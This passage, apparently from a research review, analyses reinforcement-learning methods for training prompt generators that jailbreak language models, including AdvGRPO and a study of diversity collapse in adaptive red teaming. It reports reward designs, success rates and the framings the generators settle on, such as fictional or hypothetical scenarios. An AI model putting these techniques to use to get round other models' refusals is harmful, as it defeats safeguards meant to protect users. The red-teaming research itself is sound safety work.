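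Leakage also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues compared their method with GEPA, which improves a prompt by evolutionary search. They printed a GEPA prompt for AIME that includes a worked solution to one geometry problem and ends with the statement that the final answer must be 23. On the 2025 questions, the target model scored 46.9% with this prompt, no better than the base model. The *p1* generator had less opportunity to leak answers, since it received the same general request every time and never saw the training questions.

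### One framing for every request

In red teaming, the main problem is still repetition. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a method they call AdvGRPO to train generators with 7 to 14 billion weights to make GPT-4.1 comply with harmful requests. When the largest generator wrote a single prompt per attempt, its success rate on held-out requests rose from 23.3% before training to 79.1% after.

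Unlike *p1*, AdvGRPO rewards fluency directly. A judge model scores each prompt from 0 to 10 on how faithful it is to the request (f), how well it follows the assigned strategy (s), and how coherent and fluent it is (h). The prompt's reward is

f × (s + h)/200.

A prompt that is faithful and follows the strategy but is completely incoherent would still get half the maximum reward. But training normalises this reward separately within each group of eight prompts, which can magnify small differences. If all eight get full marks for faithfulness and strategy, and seven get 9 for fluency while one gets 8, the less fluent prompt has a normalised score of −2.6 and the others +0.4. The normalised score then counts half as much as the score for the target's response.

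Training also used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1. At that weight, the 40 nats that separated a garbled prompt from a fluent one in the earlier comparison would add a penalty of 4, while the reward for the target's response can't exceed 1, though normalising the rewards makes the penalty relatively weaker. Either term could explain why the published examples are in good English. Bullwinkel and colleagues ablated other parts of the method, so their results can't show which term matters, or whether a fluent starting model would have been enough.

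The generator nevertheless settled on a few framings. It presented nearly every request as material for a thriller or crime novel. Giving the generator a separate goal for each prompt, as Beutel and colleagues did, varied the subject but not the approach.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to preserve variety. One was an entropy bonus on the first five tokens, which usually set the framing. The other, called OPEFO, separates the tokens whose updates raise entropy from those whose updates lower it, and rescales the two groups to balance them. The researchers trained three copies of the 14-billion-weight generator for 200 steps and sampled eight prompts per request.

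| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus produced a few more framings, such as documentaries and training courses, but lowered the success rate by about ten points. All the framings still placed the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. OPEFO changed very little. A generator can keep its token entropy steady by rewording its introduction to the same novel, so controlling token-level randomness doesn't control the variety of ideas.

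When Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the entropy bonus's maximum weight from 0.10 to 0.15, the generator's text became incoherent. So a fluent 14-billion-parameter model can still start producing unreadable text during training. The earlier analysis of entropy bonuses predicts this kind of failure, because the bonuses reward random tokens along with useful variety.

The design of the bonus may have worsened the problem. Its weight rises as the average reward falls, to encourage exploration when the generator is performing poorly. With a maximum of 0.15, the weight is 0.01 at a reward of 0.8 or more, 0.08 at a reward of 0.4, and 0.15 at zero. Incoherent prompts would lower the reward, which would raise the bonus and make the prompts more incoherent still. The bonus was supposed to switch off once entropy passed a cap, but the cap didn't prevent the failure.

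### Narrowing when only success counts

AdvGRPO combined several rewards, so its narrowing might have come from the fluency or strategy scores. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested a simpler reward of 1 if the prompt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The generator was again Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a smaller open model. The KL penalty's weight was 0.005, a twentieth of the weight in AdvGRPO.

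Each round trained the generator twice and then trained the target once to refuse the prompts that had worked. For each of its updates, the generator wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests. Tava limited the size of the updates and kept long prompts from receiving less weight per token, to reduce the risk that instability would cause the narrowing. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, and therefore 24 generator updates.

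To measure diversity, Tava had the generator write eight prompts for each of 26 other requests, computed the average embedding distance between prompts for the same request, and divided it by the same average before training. A value of 1 means no change, and 0.75 means the average distance fell by a quarter. Success in the table is the share of requests for which the first prompt worked against the original, untrained target.

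| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| After round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| After round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| After round 12, comparing prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success, before and after | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Final prompt length relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |

Diversity fell by 37% to 39% while first-try success rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, though, diversity rose at first, to 1.41 after one update in run 1 and to 1.66 after two updates in run 2.

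The earlier example with two good prompts and a worthless one shows how this can happen. The good prompts start with probabilities of 20% and 10% and the worthless one with 70%, which gives an entropy of 0.80. The entropy rises to 1.01 as the worthless prompt becomes less likely, and falls to 0.31 only once one good prompt dominates. A generator that starts out producing many similar bad prompts may likewise become more varied as it stops producing them, then less varied as it settles on prompts that work. Tava doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a short run could easily give the impression that training increases variety.

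Longer prompts tend to lie closer together in embedding space, so some of the measured loss of diversity may come from length. The loss is smaller among prompts of similar length. But length can't explain all of it, because run 2's prompts grew by only 16% and lost as much diversity as the other runs' prompts.

The most common framing also changed. Among the untrained generator's 20 successes across the three runs, 65% asked for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, and none used a story or hypothetical case. In the last three updates, stories and hypothetical cases made up 63% of successes. At the final update, their share was 79% in run 1 but only 32% in run 3, where three other framings were also common. Run 3 still lost just as much diversity, perhaps because it used different framings for different requests but repeated itself for each request. A classifier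 assigned the framing labels from embeddings, and no person checked them.

At most 2.9% of prompts failed Tava's validity check at any point after training began, but the check only required 20 to 1,499 characters and an opening that wasn't a stock refusal, so a garbled string of the right length would pass. The KL penalty wouldn't necessarily have prevented garbling. Prompts averaged 410 characters at the end of run 1, or roughly 90 tokens. If each token were one nat less likely under the original model than under the generator, the penalty would be 90 × 0.005 = 0.45, less than half the reward for a success. The generator started out fluent, which makes nonsense unlikely, but Tava's figures don't establish that the prompts stayed grammatical.

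The choice of when to stop training also weakens the result. Tava stopped after round 12, partly for budget reasons, after seeing diversity fall clearly below the 0.75 threshold in all three runs. Diversity fluctuated, recovering from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates in run 1, so stopping at a low point could exaggerate the loss. The reserved test requests were never used. The general decline is more convincing than the exact final values because diversity fell over the course of all three runs.

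All three runs used the same method, so they can't show what caused the decline. The target was also learning, and may have pushed the generator away from its early framings by refusing them. No run used a fixed target or a stronger KL penalty, so the effect of either change is unknown.

Some of the fall in diversity might also have happened without any collapse among the successful prompts. Nearly all of the untrained generator's prompts failed, and successful prompts may resemble one another more than failures do. A generator that kept the original model's mix of successful prompts could therefore still score lower on diversity. The untrained generator produced only 20 successful prompts, too few to measure how varied that mix was.
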